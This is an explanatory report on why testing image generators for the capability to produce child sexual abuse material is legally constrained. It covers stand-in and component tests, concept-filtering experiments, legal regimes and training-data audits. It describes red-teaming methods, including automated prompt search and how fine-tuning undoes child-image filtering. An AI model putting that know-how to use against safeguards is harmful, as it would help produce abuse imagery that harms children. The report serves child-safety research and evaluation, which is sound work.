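# Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities when the test itself is illegal

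## When does testing an AI model break the law?

Developers, governments and outside researchers test whether people could use AI models to cause serious harm, such as by building a weapon, breaking into a computer network or generating sexual images of children. For most of these harms, someone can lawfully run the test directly, at least under controlled conditions. The main exception is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), images or videos of the sexual abuse of children. In many countries it is a crime to make or keep such an image even if a computer generated it, and safety researchers are generally not exempt.

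AI-generated child sexual abuse material is already in circulation. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British hotline with legal permission to view and keep abuse imagery. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) says its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The foundation describes this as a 26,385% increase, a figure that is so large partly because the starting number was so small. The analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they saw that year. The foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) reports more AI abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) puts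 the half-year figure at 6,310 still images, against a little over 4,500 for all of 2025. These figures cover only what analysts assessed, so they depend on what the public reports and where the analysts look. AI material remains a small share of all the abuse imagery that the hotline handles.

### The direct test

Testers usually find out what a model can do through direct testing, which researchers also call generative evaluation. They prompt the model for the harmful output and inspect what it produces. A tester writes a set of requests, some plain and some disguised, runs each several times, and has a person or a second program score the results. In red teaming, testers act as attackers and look for requests that get past the safeguards, and developers use the findings to patch the model before release.

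The direct test is attractive because it requires very little inference. If the model produces the harmful output once, the tester knows it can. Failures are weaker evidence that it can't, since different wording or a little extra training might have succeeded. But a developer can still learn something from repeated failures about how hard the model is to misuse.

*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, explains that evaluation normally relies on prompting, but intentionally generating CSAM is illegal in the United States. A test that showed a model could produce CSAM would therefore itself be an offence. The paper reports that developers either test a related lawful concept instead or avoid such testing entirely. Researchers also have no standard test set, because the same laws keep them from the images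 it would contain. Having software score the outputs and delete them unseen does not obviously help, since making the images is illegal even if nobody looks at them.

### What there is to inspect instead

Testers who cannot look at a model's output can examine the model itself. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, learned from examples. When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, people can use the model only through the company's service, and the company can refuse requests and filter outputs. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot see how people then use or change it, and users can remove the filters. According to Kale and colleagues, most AI-generated abuse material, and most of the models optimised to make it, derive from openly released models.

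Many image and video generators are diffusion models. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing some of it in each of a series of steps, guided by the text prompt. It often works on a latent state, a compressed numerical array much smaller than the finished picture, which a decoder turns into pixels only at the end. During these steps, the model's internal layers compute intermediate numbers called activations. These are new for every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one run to the next. A tester can record the latent state or the activations without decoding a picture.

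Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small, specific set of examples. This takes fewer computing resources with an adaptor, usually LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and stores only a correction to them. If the weights of one layer form a table W with d rows and k columns, the adaptor stores two thin tables, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r is small. The adapted layer then uses W + BA in place of W. With d and k at 1,000 and r at 10, the adaptor stores 20,000 numbers, while a full correction would take a million. People can share the adaptor as a small file, separately from the base model, but it doesn't work without that model.

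Offenders trade such files. In December 2025, Internet Watch Foundation analysts found 202 models on a single dark-web forum, including some that reproduce the likeness of identified victims. These models are specialized, meaning that someone fine-tuned them directly on one kind of content. Capability is broader and covers anything someone can get a model to produce. A general-purpose generator with no specialization may still have the capability, because it can combine things it learned from separate, lawful pictures. Some of the laws below apply only to specialized models, and others apply to the images that any model produces.

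### The acts in a test

A single test can involve several acts that criminal law handles separately. The tester asks for the prohibited image, which may count as an attempt even if the model refuses. If the model generates the image, the tester's computer then holds it. The tester may also have real abuse images, as training examples or as a reference for scoring. The tester has a copy of the model too, unless it runs on somebody else's server. Finally, the tester may pass any of these on to a colleague who checks the result or to the company that built the model.

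### United States federal law

Two sets of federal provisions matter. The first is the child pornography statutes (Congress used that term; several appeals courts now prefer CSAM). Their definition, in 18 U.S.C. § 2256, covers visual depictions of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct if production involved a real minor, if the image was altered so that an identifiable minor appears in it, or if the image is computer-generated and indistinguishable from one of a real minor. Under section 2256(5), "visual depiction" includes undeveloped film and stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". An unopened file can therefore count, and perhaps data that has not yet been turned into a picture can too, which matters for methods that stop a diffusion model before the decoder.

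The second set is obscenity law. 18 U.S.C. § 1466A makes it a crime to produce, distribute, receive or possess an obscene visual depiction of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, or to attempt to do so. Prosecutors do not have to show that the minor exists. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, they can use the CSAM statutes when an AI image depicts a real child and the obscenity statutes when the image is entirely AI-generated.

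The last part of the three-part test for obscenity is that the work, taken as a whole, lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. On its wording, this part concerns the value of the image itself, not the tester's reasons for making it. A laboratory would therefore be taking a risk if it relied on a court to treat the scientific purpose of a test as scientific value in the image.

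The Seventh Circuit issued the most important recent ruling, *United States v. Anderegg*, on 25 August 2026. According to the government, the defendant used an image generator on his own laptop to make hundreds of photorealistic images of children, and sent such material to a minor. Prosecutors charged him with production, distribution, transfer to a minor and possession, but conceded that the images showed no actual child. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the appeals court agreed.

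The reasoning runs through three Supreme Court cases:

- In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Court held that people have a right to possess obscene material in the privacy of their own home.
- In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it allowed states to punish home possession all the same, where the images depict actual children.
- In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) it rejected the government's arguments for banning virtual images that involve no real child.

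If the images show no real child, the 1969 rule applies rather than the 1990 exception. The appeals judges wrote that advances in the technology made them concerned about where these lines now fall, but that they were not free to redraw them. Two of the three also wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court to revisit its 2002 decision, according to El Espectador's *Corte de EE. UU. avala guardar en casa imágenes de abuso infantil*. According to the same article, the premise that there is no victim may be false if a model learned from real abuse images, but the judges could not resolve this issue on the record before them.

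The ruling gives a tester almost no protection, because the production, distribution and transfer charges all stand. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, cited in El Espectador, points out that it protects only possession in the home, so people can still be prosecuted for producing the material, downloading it from someone else or taking it out of the house. A direct test requires producing the material, and it takes place in a laboratory rather than a home. The tester also cannot know in advance that the output will show no real child, since a model fine-tuned on pictures of victims may well reproduce their faces. If it does, the stricter set of statutes applies.

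### United Kingdom law

Britain has no real counterpart to the American protection for home possession, according to Gullon-Scott's *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (2026). The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers pseudo-photographs as well as photographs. The government's factsheet on abuse material, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), defines a pseudo-photograph as any image, made by computer graphics or otherwise, that "appears to be a photograph". The law applies whether or not a real child was involved. Making, possessing and distributing AI-generated CSAM are all illegal, and a separate offence of possessing "prohibited images" extends to drawings and other pictures that nobody would mistake for a photograph. Like American law, the 1978 Act also covers data that can be converted into an image.

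Until this year, the law did not cover the model itself. Someone could fine-tune an image generator on abuse imagery and sell the result, and as late as May 2026 the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* described such models as "not currently illegal". Section 72 of the Act creates a new offence for England and Wales, with parallel sections for Northern Ireland and Scotland. It will be a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a thing for use in creating child sexual abuse material (CSAM). "Thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so it covers an adaptor file. The maximum sentence is five years.

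The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the model for. A general-purpose generator that offenders misuse is not a "CSA image-generator" merely because it can produce such images, and the government says in the factsheet that the offence will not criminalise AI developers.

The offence may not be in force yet. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but only certain provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In August, the official text still marked section 72 as "prospective". Press accounts that describe adapting a model as already a crime, such as the one in The Free Press Journal, may therefore be premature.

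### Germany and the European Union

Germany punishes the generation, possession and distribution of CSAM under criminal provisions heavily influenced by European law. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) analyzed hypothetical cases with two public prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars. In each case a user asks a model for CSAM, but the cases differ in facts such as whether the model runs on the user's own machine, what its purpose is and how good its content moderation is.

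A paper on AI-generated images under German law concludes that the main offender is generally the person who generates the image, provided that they act with at least conditional intent. Conditional intent means, roughly, that someone foresees the result as possible and accepts it. This standard is awkward for testers, because a red-teamer who sends a model a hundred requests to see whether any work does not want the image but plainly expects that they might get it. The paper is about misuse, not testing, so applying its general rule to red-teamers is an extrapolation.

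In Germany, only individuals can be criminally liable, not companies. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues find that an independent developer, a company's legal representative or a researcher who publishes a model may be liable for assisting the user's offence. Liability depends on intent and on facts such as the developer's expertise, the moderation in place and whether the product makes it easy to share results. The model's purpose can also matter. Their analysis covers only realistic images, since German law only partly criminalises acts involving cartoons and other artistic depictions.

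A proposed revision of the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse would criminalise creating, fine-tuning, possessing, distributing or offering AI models designed to produce CSAM. It was still under negotiation when the Internet Watch Foundation wrote its 2026 report. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, by contrast, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and AI-generated CSAM that apply from 2 December 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Because these bans are part of the EU's regulation of AI, they do not replace national criminal law on who may make or hold an image.

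### Who may do what

Kale and colleagues use a table to set out the position of four groups, mainly from an American and Western point of view. "Hashes" are digital fingerprints that let a company recognise known illegal files without keeping copies.

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
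| Access hashes of CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

The exceptions for developers are narrow. In certain cases, a company may be allowed to extract embeddings (numerical summaries of an image) from CSAM it has detected on its own platform and use them to train a detector. To work with the material more directly, it must partner with a hotline or the police.

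The bottom row is the one that matters for the direct test. Hotlines can legally store the material and give other institutions limited, secure access to it for building detection tools, but they cannot generate it, so they cannot directly test whether a model will do so. The police can, but Kale and colleagues note that they may lack the budget or technical expertise. The companies that have both are in the second column. Britain has begun to change this by providing for authorised testing, which the Internet Watch Foundation has welcomed.

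### Inspecting a model means holding it

The table has no row for possessing a suspect model. A tester who examines a model's weights or activations instead of prompting it avoids generating illegal output, but normally has to possess the weights to examine them, and that possession may itself be illegal.

In Britain, once section 72 is in force, a researcher who downloads a suspect adaptor will possess something that may be a CSA image-generator. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has a defence for people who did not know what they had and had no cause to suspect it, but a researcher who downloaded the file because it looked suspicious can hardly use it. Another defence covers people who received the item unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, so it does not fit a researcher who went looking for one. The remaining defence is for people acting to prevent, detect or investigate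 crime. A moderator who checks uploads at a model-hosting site seems to have a good claim to it. A university group that collects adaptors to publish a paper on a detection method has a less certain claim, and the burden of proof is on the defendant.

Two further provisions raise the stakes for institutions. If an organisation commits the offence, a director or manager who consented to it commits it as well. And the offence follows British nationals and British companies abroad, so renting a server in another country is no way round it. Even a successful defence under this section covers only the generator. Anyone who goes on to run it and produces an image faces the older offences, which have narrower defences of their own. (The Act also lets the Secretary of State permit organisations to hold generators for testing.)

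The United States has less law on possessing a model. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, no federal law explicitly criminalises CSAM generators. Kale and colleagues nevertheless warn that seeking out models trained on CSAM may expose researchers to risk. Compiling a list of known abusive models can mean visiting dark-web sites dedicated to child abuse, where a visitor may end up with images as well as models. Diffusion models also sometimes memorise individual training pictures well enough for researchers to recover them. If a model has memorised an abuse image, a prosecutor could try to argue that its weights are, in the statute's words, stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". It is far from clear that the argument would succeed, but a university lawyer asked to approve a project would have to consider it.

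Passing a model on is legally riskier than keeping it. Under the British offence, sending a suspect adaptor to a second laboratory to replicate a result counts as supply. In Germany, publishing a model can make the publisher liable for assistance. Researchers normally check each other's claims by sharing data and models, which is difficult under these laws.

### Barriers of other kinds

The direct test also runs into difficulty for harms other than CSAM, but for different reasons, and the differences affect which workaround is available.

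When a test involves classified or export-controlled knowledge, its legality depends on who the tester is. The people who can judge whether a chatbot's answers would help someone design a nuclear weapon hold security clearances and may not tell others what they find. In the United States, nuclear weapon-design information counts as restricted data wherever it originates, so a correct answer from a model could put secret material on an uncleared company's computer. Under export rules, disclosing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export even if both people are in the same room. Cleared staff can still run these tests on approved machines.

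The obstacle to testing models on hazardous biological information is mostly the danger of the information rather than the law. Asking a model how a pathogen spreads is usually legal, and much of what it might reply is in published papers. But a good set of test questions with correct answers is also a guide for someone who wants to do harm, which is a reason to keep it secret. Checking whether the model's instructions work would mean following them in a laboratory, and only registered laboratories may do that for the most dangerous organisms.

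Whether a cyberattack is legal depends on permission. Kale and colleagues point out that it is legal to develop examples of malware and train models on them, and that leading AI companies build such datasets. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 in Britain make it a crime to access somebody's computer without authorisation. A tester can therefore let the model carry out a real attack on a practice network, or on a system whose owner has consented. Testing for CSAM can't be authorised this way, because there is no owner who could consent.

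Testing can still harm reviewers psychologically even when the law permits it. Kale and colleagues list trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder among the risks of being exposed to CSAM and of trying to elicit it from a model. A permitted tester, or a police unit with full legal authority, still needs either people to confirm what a model has produced or a classifier good enough to replace them, and training that classifier requires examples that people have already viewed and labelled.

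## What can a lawful stand-in test show?

Testers who cannot legally ask a model for CSAM can test related abilities and infer from the results whether it could produce such material. In a component test, they check separately whether the model can depict children and whether it can depict adult nudity or sexual content, then infer whether it could combine the two. In a stand-in test, they check whether the model can combine a harmless pair of concepts, such as a child and glasses. Both tests rely on concept fusion, a model's ability to combine two concepts that it never saw together in training.

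### From the components to the combination

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a set of principles and recommended practices for developers, describes the component test in a footnote as one option for red teams that have to stay within the law. The team assesses whether the model can produce adult sexual content, including content that depicts a specific individual, and whether it can produce representations of children. If it does both readily, and is also good at combining attributes it learned separately, this "may indicate" a high propensity to produce CSAM. Thorn adds that when and how models combine attributes this way is still an open research question.

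The rule loses some of this caution in retelling. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, gives it as the claim that a model is capable of generating sexual pictures of children if it can create an image of a child and an image of a nude adult. That version drops the condition about combining. Written out in full, the inference needs four premises:

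1. The model can depict children.
2. The model can depict adult nudity or sexual content.
3. The model can combine concepts that it learned from separate pictures.
4. The model can do with this particular pair of concepts what it can do with other pairs.

Ordinary prompts will usually show whether the model can depict children and, separately, adult nudity. Prompts that pair harmless concepts will show whether it can combine concepts. The last premise, which I'll call transfer, is the only one a tester cannot check directly, because doing so would require generating the prohibited image.

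Even if transfer holds, the component test can't distinguish a model fine-tuned on abuse imagery from any other model that can depict both children and adult nudity. It also doesn't measure how much effort combining the two would take.

A negative result can be more informative. If a model cannot draw people at all, it cannot draw this combination either. After OpenAI researchers removed pictures of people from a generator's training data, they could not prompt it to produce an image of a person. But the result holds only for the model as tested, since later fine-tuning can supply the missing component.

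The component test also carries some legal risk. Thorn warns that a model may produce abuse imagery in response to an innocuous prompt. A tester who asks only for adult content may therefore end up with an illegal file.

### Blond hair and glasses

Kale and colleagues tested whether image models can combine concepts that never appear together in their training data. They used CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs labelled by attribute, to train small image generators on pictures of blond people without glasses and people with glasses whose hair was another colour. If the labels are right, no training picture showed a blond person in glasses, but the trained models still generated such people.

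The researchers then kept 4,000 pictures of people with the chosen hair colour and varied the number of pictures with glasses from 64 to 4,000. With 750 pictures of glasses, about 0.1% of the generated images showed the combination, and with 1,000, 1.5% did. The researchers describe this as a sharp threshold and note that earlier work on synthetic images also found one.

The second part of the experiment makes it much less plausible that developers could prevent a dangerous capability by keeping a concept just below the threshold. The researchers used black hair instead of blond, and a sampling method that deliberately steered the model towards both attributes. With only 64 pictures of glasses, the model produced the combination about 9% of the time, and with 250, about 27%.

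Kale and colleagues call the first measurement propensity (what the model tends to produce) and the second capability (what a person can get out of it by trying). The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable because the hair colour changed along with the sampling method, and some of the gap may come from black hair being easier to combine with glasses. But a tester who measured only propensity would have judged a model with 750 pictures of glasses almost incapable of the combination, and that judgement could be badly wrong.

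The experiment is good evidence that fusion happens, but weaker evidence about where the threshold lies in a commercial system, since these models had 295 million parameters and produced faces 128 pixels square. The paper does not establish how the threshold changes with scale.

### Children in glasses after filtering

Thorn advises developers of open models to keep pictures of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing children from the data would work, using glasses in place of sexual content. They chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether they look like a child.

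The researchers first had to choose a filter, so they compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned images, including age estimators, keyword lists and models that answer questions about a picture. None found every child. The filter they chose combined a question-answering model with a list of 556 words and phrases for children. On CC3M, a dataset of 2.3 million captioned web images, it caught 93.9% of the pictures that contained a child. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures that didn't. The word matching counted listed words even when they appeared inside other words, such as "brat" in "celebration".

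In this study, the filter removed 94% of child images from CC3M and about 87% from the larger LAION-Face dataset, which has 34.3 million images. Accounts of the study usually give only the 94% figure. A better combination existed but would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to run. The researchers estimate that filtering left at least 9,800 child images in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face.

They then trained image generators on the filtered and unfiltered versions of each dataset, keeping everything else the same, including the order of the data and the starting weights. To save computing power, they trained only the denoising network and reused existing components for processing prompts and for encoding and decoding images. They tested the models with 900 prompts built from a template and with an automated search for prompts that worked better. Paid raters scored each image from −3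 to 3 for how confident they were that it showed a child wearing glasses, and a score of 1 or more counted as a success.

Creţu and colleagues mainly measured how many queries someone would need to get a success. If each query succeeds independently with probability r, the probability of at least one success in n queries is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. They report Q, the smallest n for which this probability reaches 95%. A Q of 12, for example, means that a little under one image in four is a success.

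| Model and method | Queries needed, CC3M / LAION-Face | Mean perceived age of the child, CC3M / LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, template prompts | baseline | 7.6 / 7.4 |
| Filtered, template prompts | 12 / 9 | 15.0 / 15.4 |
| Filtered, automated prompt search | 9 / 7 | 14.6 / 13.9 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned on child images | baseline + 1 / same as baseline | 11.3 / 9.9 |

Filtering had an effect. Raters were about two points less confident on the seven-point scale that the filtered models' images showed a child in glasses, and the children they did see looked seven to eight years older once the analysis controlled for image style and quality. But a dozen queries is very little work, and fine-tuning the filtered models on a small set of ordinary pictures of children, none chosen for showing glasses, removed nearly all of the extra effort and more than half of the age difference.

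The filter also had side effects. For instance, the LAION-Face model became worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of the playground pictures in that dataset include children.

The researchers also adapted filtered and unfiltered models to the likenesses of three child actors, and found no significant difference in how well the two performed. The comparison used ten images per child from each model and five internal raters, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also raised an ethical problem that a harmless stand-in is supposed to avoid, because the team took public photographs from the children's social media profiles. They wrote afterwards that they had considered whether they should have bought posed stock photographs instead.

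The filter was imperfect, which weakens the filtered models as a test of fusion. Some of the child images left in the data may well have shown children in glasses, so the models could have learned the combination directly. Creţu and colleagues tested the case of perfect filtering separately, using an existing generator and a cartoon character that first appeared after its training, so the model could not have seen it. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of it, 87 of 100 generated images showed the character wearing glasses. This suggests that a model that has never seen a concept can learn it through fine-tuning and combine it with something it already knew.

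Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filters give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. Their evidence supports this conclusion well for the stand-in, but they say they cannot confirm that it transfers to CSAM, because testing this would be illegal in their jurisdictions.

### When a stand-in overstates the danger

Glasses may be too easy a stand-in. They are a small object in a predictable place, and they appear on people of all ages in training data. Adult sexual content shows adults, so a model may learn adult features as part of the concept and have more trouble separating the two. It could then pass the glasses test and still fail at the prohibited combination. Creţu and colleagues accept that CSAM is more complex than their stand-in, but I know of no measurement that settles how large this effect is.

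The scoring can also overstate the danger. For the filtered models, an image counted as a success if a rater was slightly confident that it showed someone under 18, and the subjects of successful images looked about 15 on average. This threshold is right for a law that protects everyone under 18. But a single success rate doesn't show the change in age, so the researchers reported that separately.

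A stand-in result can also mislead when testers apply it to a product rather than to a model. A request for a child wearing glasses doesn't trigger any safeguards, so it tests what the model can draw but not the prompt filters and output classifiers that a company adds. For a hosted service, the result may therefore greatly overstate what a user could obtain. This is mostly not a problem for open-weight models, because users can remove the filters.

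### When it understates the danger

A tester who stops at a fixed list of prompts can easily make the opposite error. Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. By the formula above, the true success rate could still be about 1% per attempt, and at that rate someone who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation assumes that the offender's prompts are no better than the tester's.

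Creţu and colleagues suggest comparing the offender's total time with a limit, t_max, that the developer considers safe, which might be 20 years. If adapting the model takes time t₁, and generating and checking each of Q images takes t₂, the defence holds against that method when t₁ + t₂Q is at least t_max. If the method needs only a handful of queries, the defence has failed. The defence may still fail when the method needs many queries, because offenders may share costs, rent computers or be patient, and some untested method may be faster.

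Harmless research models can also be weaker than the systems they represent. The filtered LAION-Face model needed fewer queries than the filtered CC3M model, and Creţu and colleagues expect generation to get easier still with larger datasets and newer designs. Their stand-in also covers only images with a visible face.

A stand-in test will miss anything that depends on the prohibited material itself. If a developer's training data contained abuse images, as some large web datasets have, the model may have learned the combination directly, and its performance on children in glasses would not show this. It also would not show whether someone had deliberately fine-tuned the model on abuse imagery.

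Finally, offenders can use more than one model and more than one request. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), guidance from an industry body for child safety, recommends testing interactions over several steps, in several languages and across different media. It warns that tests based only on static prompts or laboratory conditions may miss emerging threats. Even if a test shows that a single image model fails at a combination, someone might still reach the same result by passing material between several tools.

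### What would count as calibration

To calibrate a stand-in test, a body with legal authority to run the direct test would measure how often each of a varied set of models produces the prohibited output under a fixed amount of effort, then compare those rates with the models' stand-in scores. If both tests ranked the models in roughly the same order, the stand-in would be useful for comparing models. To set a pass mark, the testers would also need to check, on models they had not used to choose it, how many dangerous models score below it and how many harmless ones score above it. Neither Kale and colleagues nor Creţu and colleagues could make such a comparison. The comparison is much easier for cyberattacks, because testers can lawfully run the direct test as well.

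A tester could lawfully run a partial check by trying many harmless pairs of concepts, of varying difficulty, on the same models and seeing whether success with one pair predicts success with another. One pair could combine adult nudity with an attribute that rarely accompanies it in training data, which would show whether models can separate nudity from its usual context without involving children. If the harmless pairs failed to predict each other, there would be little reason to trust any of them as a guide to CSAM. Successful predictions would make them more credible guides, but applying the results to CSAM would still be an extrapolation.

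Evidence from actual misuse could also help validate a stand-in test. Kale and colleagues suggest tracing circulating AI-generated abuse material back to its source models, as an indirect measure of how well safeguards work. If models with high stand-in scores turned up more often than others with a similar number of users, that would support the test. Adjusting for the number of users is important because a popular model will turn up often even if it is no more capable than its rivals.

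### What developers say they do

According to Thorn, eleven companies have publicly committed to the Safety by Design principles, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The principles ask developers to stress-test their models for the capability to produce abuse material "within the bounds of law". This leaves developers a lot of discretion. For instance, Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to assess its own models before hosting them, "e.g. via red teaming or phased deployment". The video-generation company Runway has since said in *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) that its approach closely aligns with the principles.

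Outsiders can't easily tell how much testing follows from these commitments. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but the company's earlier post on the subject did not explain how. Most companies don't discuss such work publicly, and Mithani suggests they may fear the legal consequences.

Kale and colleagues reviewed the public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a model card or system card, a document in which a developer describes a model and its risks. Only two of these cards, both for versions of OpenAI's Sora video generator, had sections explicitly discussing child safety and CSAM. The audit covered only documents, so a developer that published nothing may still have run tests.

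A 2025 Stanford report by Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Liu, based on research with platforms, police, educators and others, found that some developers avoid this testing entirely. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* attributes this to legal risk, which it says is hindering red teaming for CSAM at mainstream AI companies.

Even Thorn does less red teaming than it would like. David Rust-Smith, one of its senior engineers, told Mithani that there is too much legal uncertainty about which parts are risky. Thorn's *Red teaming for AI companies* does describe sessions that Thorn runs for these companies to look for child-safety vulnerabilities. In December 2025, Thorn announced a safety protocol written with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Thorn (2025) says the protocol covers the whole life of a system,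 from training to the hosting of models and content.

The Technology Coalition's July 2026 guidance accepts that red teams may have to use lawful content and scenarios instead of illegal ones. It says these constraints "limit what testing can reveal" but the results still give meaningful insight into a system's weaknesses. It advises consulting child-safety and legal experts to decide which risks a team can test directly and which need a proxy. Because a lawful test can still produce an illegal image by accident, companies should also settle their reporting procedures in advance. The coalition has written a template for reporting such images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American hotline. The template states that the image came from a test and that there is no suspect or victim of the usual kind.

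Much of the guidance is about how to interpret the results. A count of 500 harmful outputs is far worse in 1,000 attempts than in 10 million. A rising count may mean that a model has become more dangerous, or that testers have become better at finding problems. Experts testing by hand can find new kinds of attack, but their results generally don't give representative failure rates. Automated testing covers more cases but is more likely to miss an unfamiliar method. The coalition therefore warns against comparing failure counts between companies, or between years at one company, unless the tests are comparable.

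## What can an audit of the training data show?

An audit of the training data looks directly for real abuse images, whereas a stand-in test cannot show whether a developer trained a model on them. The auditor doesn't have to prompt the model, and software can do most of the searching without anyone seeing a picture.

### Screening files without viewing them

Auditors rely mainly on hash matching, which compares each file's hash with those of known illegal files. Many image datasets are lists of web links with captions, so the auditor's software must first fetch each file or pass the link to a service that does. The software or service then computes an exact hash, a perceptual hash or both.

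An exact (cryptographic) hash is a short string computed from all the data in a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and in practice different files never do, so a copy that someone has resized or saved in another format won't match. A perceptual hash summarises what the picture looks like, so near-copies get similar hashes. The software measures the distance between a new file's hash and each hash on the list, and counts a match when the distance is at most some threshold. It misses altered copies if the threshold is too low and flags unrelated pictures if the threshold is too high.

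Hashes can't identify abuse images that no hotline has seen before. Auditors look for those with classifiers trained to recognise such material. They also run nearest-neighbour searches, which convert each image to an embedding and pick out the ones closest to known abuse images. These methods produce only candidates, which a hotline or the police must confirm.

The main American list belongs to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list for companies. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, which use them voluntarily. Federal law lets it share hashes with online providers so that they can stop the exploitation of children, but a university group is not normally a provider. Security is another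 reason to restrict the list, because an offender with a copy could check which files investigators already know about.

Most American institutions are not allowed to view the material, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, so even outside researchers with a list usually could not check a match themselves. Instead, they usually send links or hashes to an authorised service, which returns only the result.

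### The LAION-5B audit

The best-known audit of this kind is *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to more than five billion images on the open web. The nonprofit LAION had released the dataset, and developers had used parts of it to train popular image generators. Thiel told Tech Policy Press that the work began in about September 2023, and the report came out on 20 December.

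Thiel combined perceptual hashes, exact hashes, nearest-neighbour searches and classifiers. The hashes identified many hundreds of known abuse images, and the other methods found new candidates that outside organisations then verified. The audit found 3,226 suspected entries, of which these organisations had validated 1,008 by publication. The remaining entries were unconfirmed, but not necessarily harmless.

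Even the larger figure is less than one entry in a million, but it is probably an undercount. Many links no longer worked by the time of the audit, and the lists contain only material that somebody has already found and reviewed. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) points out that the researchers also examined only a small part of the data used to train large models.

LAION-5B held links, so a copy of the dataset did not contain the pictures. But Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had used the links to download the full dataset had CSAM unless they "took some extraordinary measures to stop it".

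LAION told Fortune (2023) that it had taken its datasets down "in an abundance of caution" and would make sure they were safe before republishing them. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It had removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 validated entries, by matching the dataset against lists of links and image hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and others. LAION did not have to open any of the images, but it could remove only what its partners' lists contained. The new release did not affect old copies of the dataset or models already trained on it.

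### Amazon's million matches

Large companies now scan their own training data. David Rust-Smith of Thorn told Bloomberg there had been "a big shift in the last year" in requests for help with cleaning datasets (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, republished in The Star, 2026). Google and OpenAI said their scans had found potential CSAM, which they reported to NCMEC. Meta and Anthropic said they scan too. Anthropic said it had not reported any such material from its training data, and Meta did not say whether it had found any.

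Amazon reported far more than anyone else. In 2025, it scanned billions of publicly available files and found 1,098,047 possible matches, which it removed before training and reported to NCMEC. After people reviewed the matches, the company confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671 reports (99.60%) as false positives. Amazon (2026) also gave these figures to Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, in April.

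So many matches were wrong partly because Amazon had deliberately chosen an over-inclusive threshold, and partly because abuse images are rare in web data. If "billions" means at least two billion files, fewer than one harmless file in 1,800 triggered a false match, yet 249 of every 250 matches were wrong. An unreviewed match from a scan of this size is therefore weak evidence of abuse material. People still had to look at flagged images to review the matches, but far fewer than if they had checked the whole dataset.

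The false positive figure comes from Amazon, and outsiders would have struggled to check it from the original reports. According to *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports contained neither the files nor their hashes. NCMEC also said it had learned of the false positives only about a week before the Bloomberg story.

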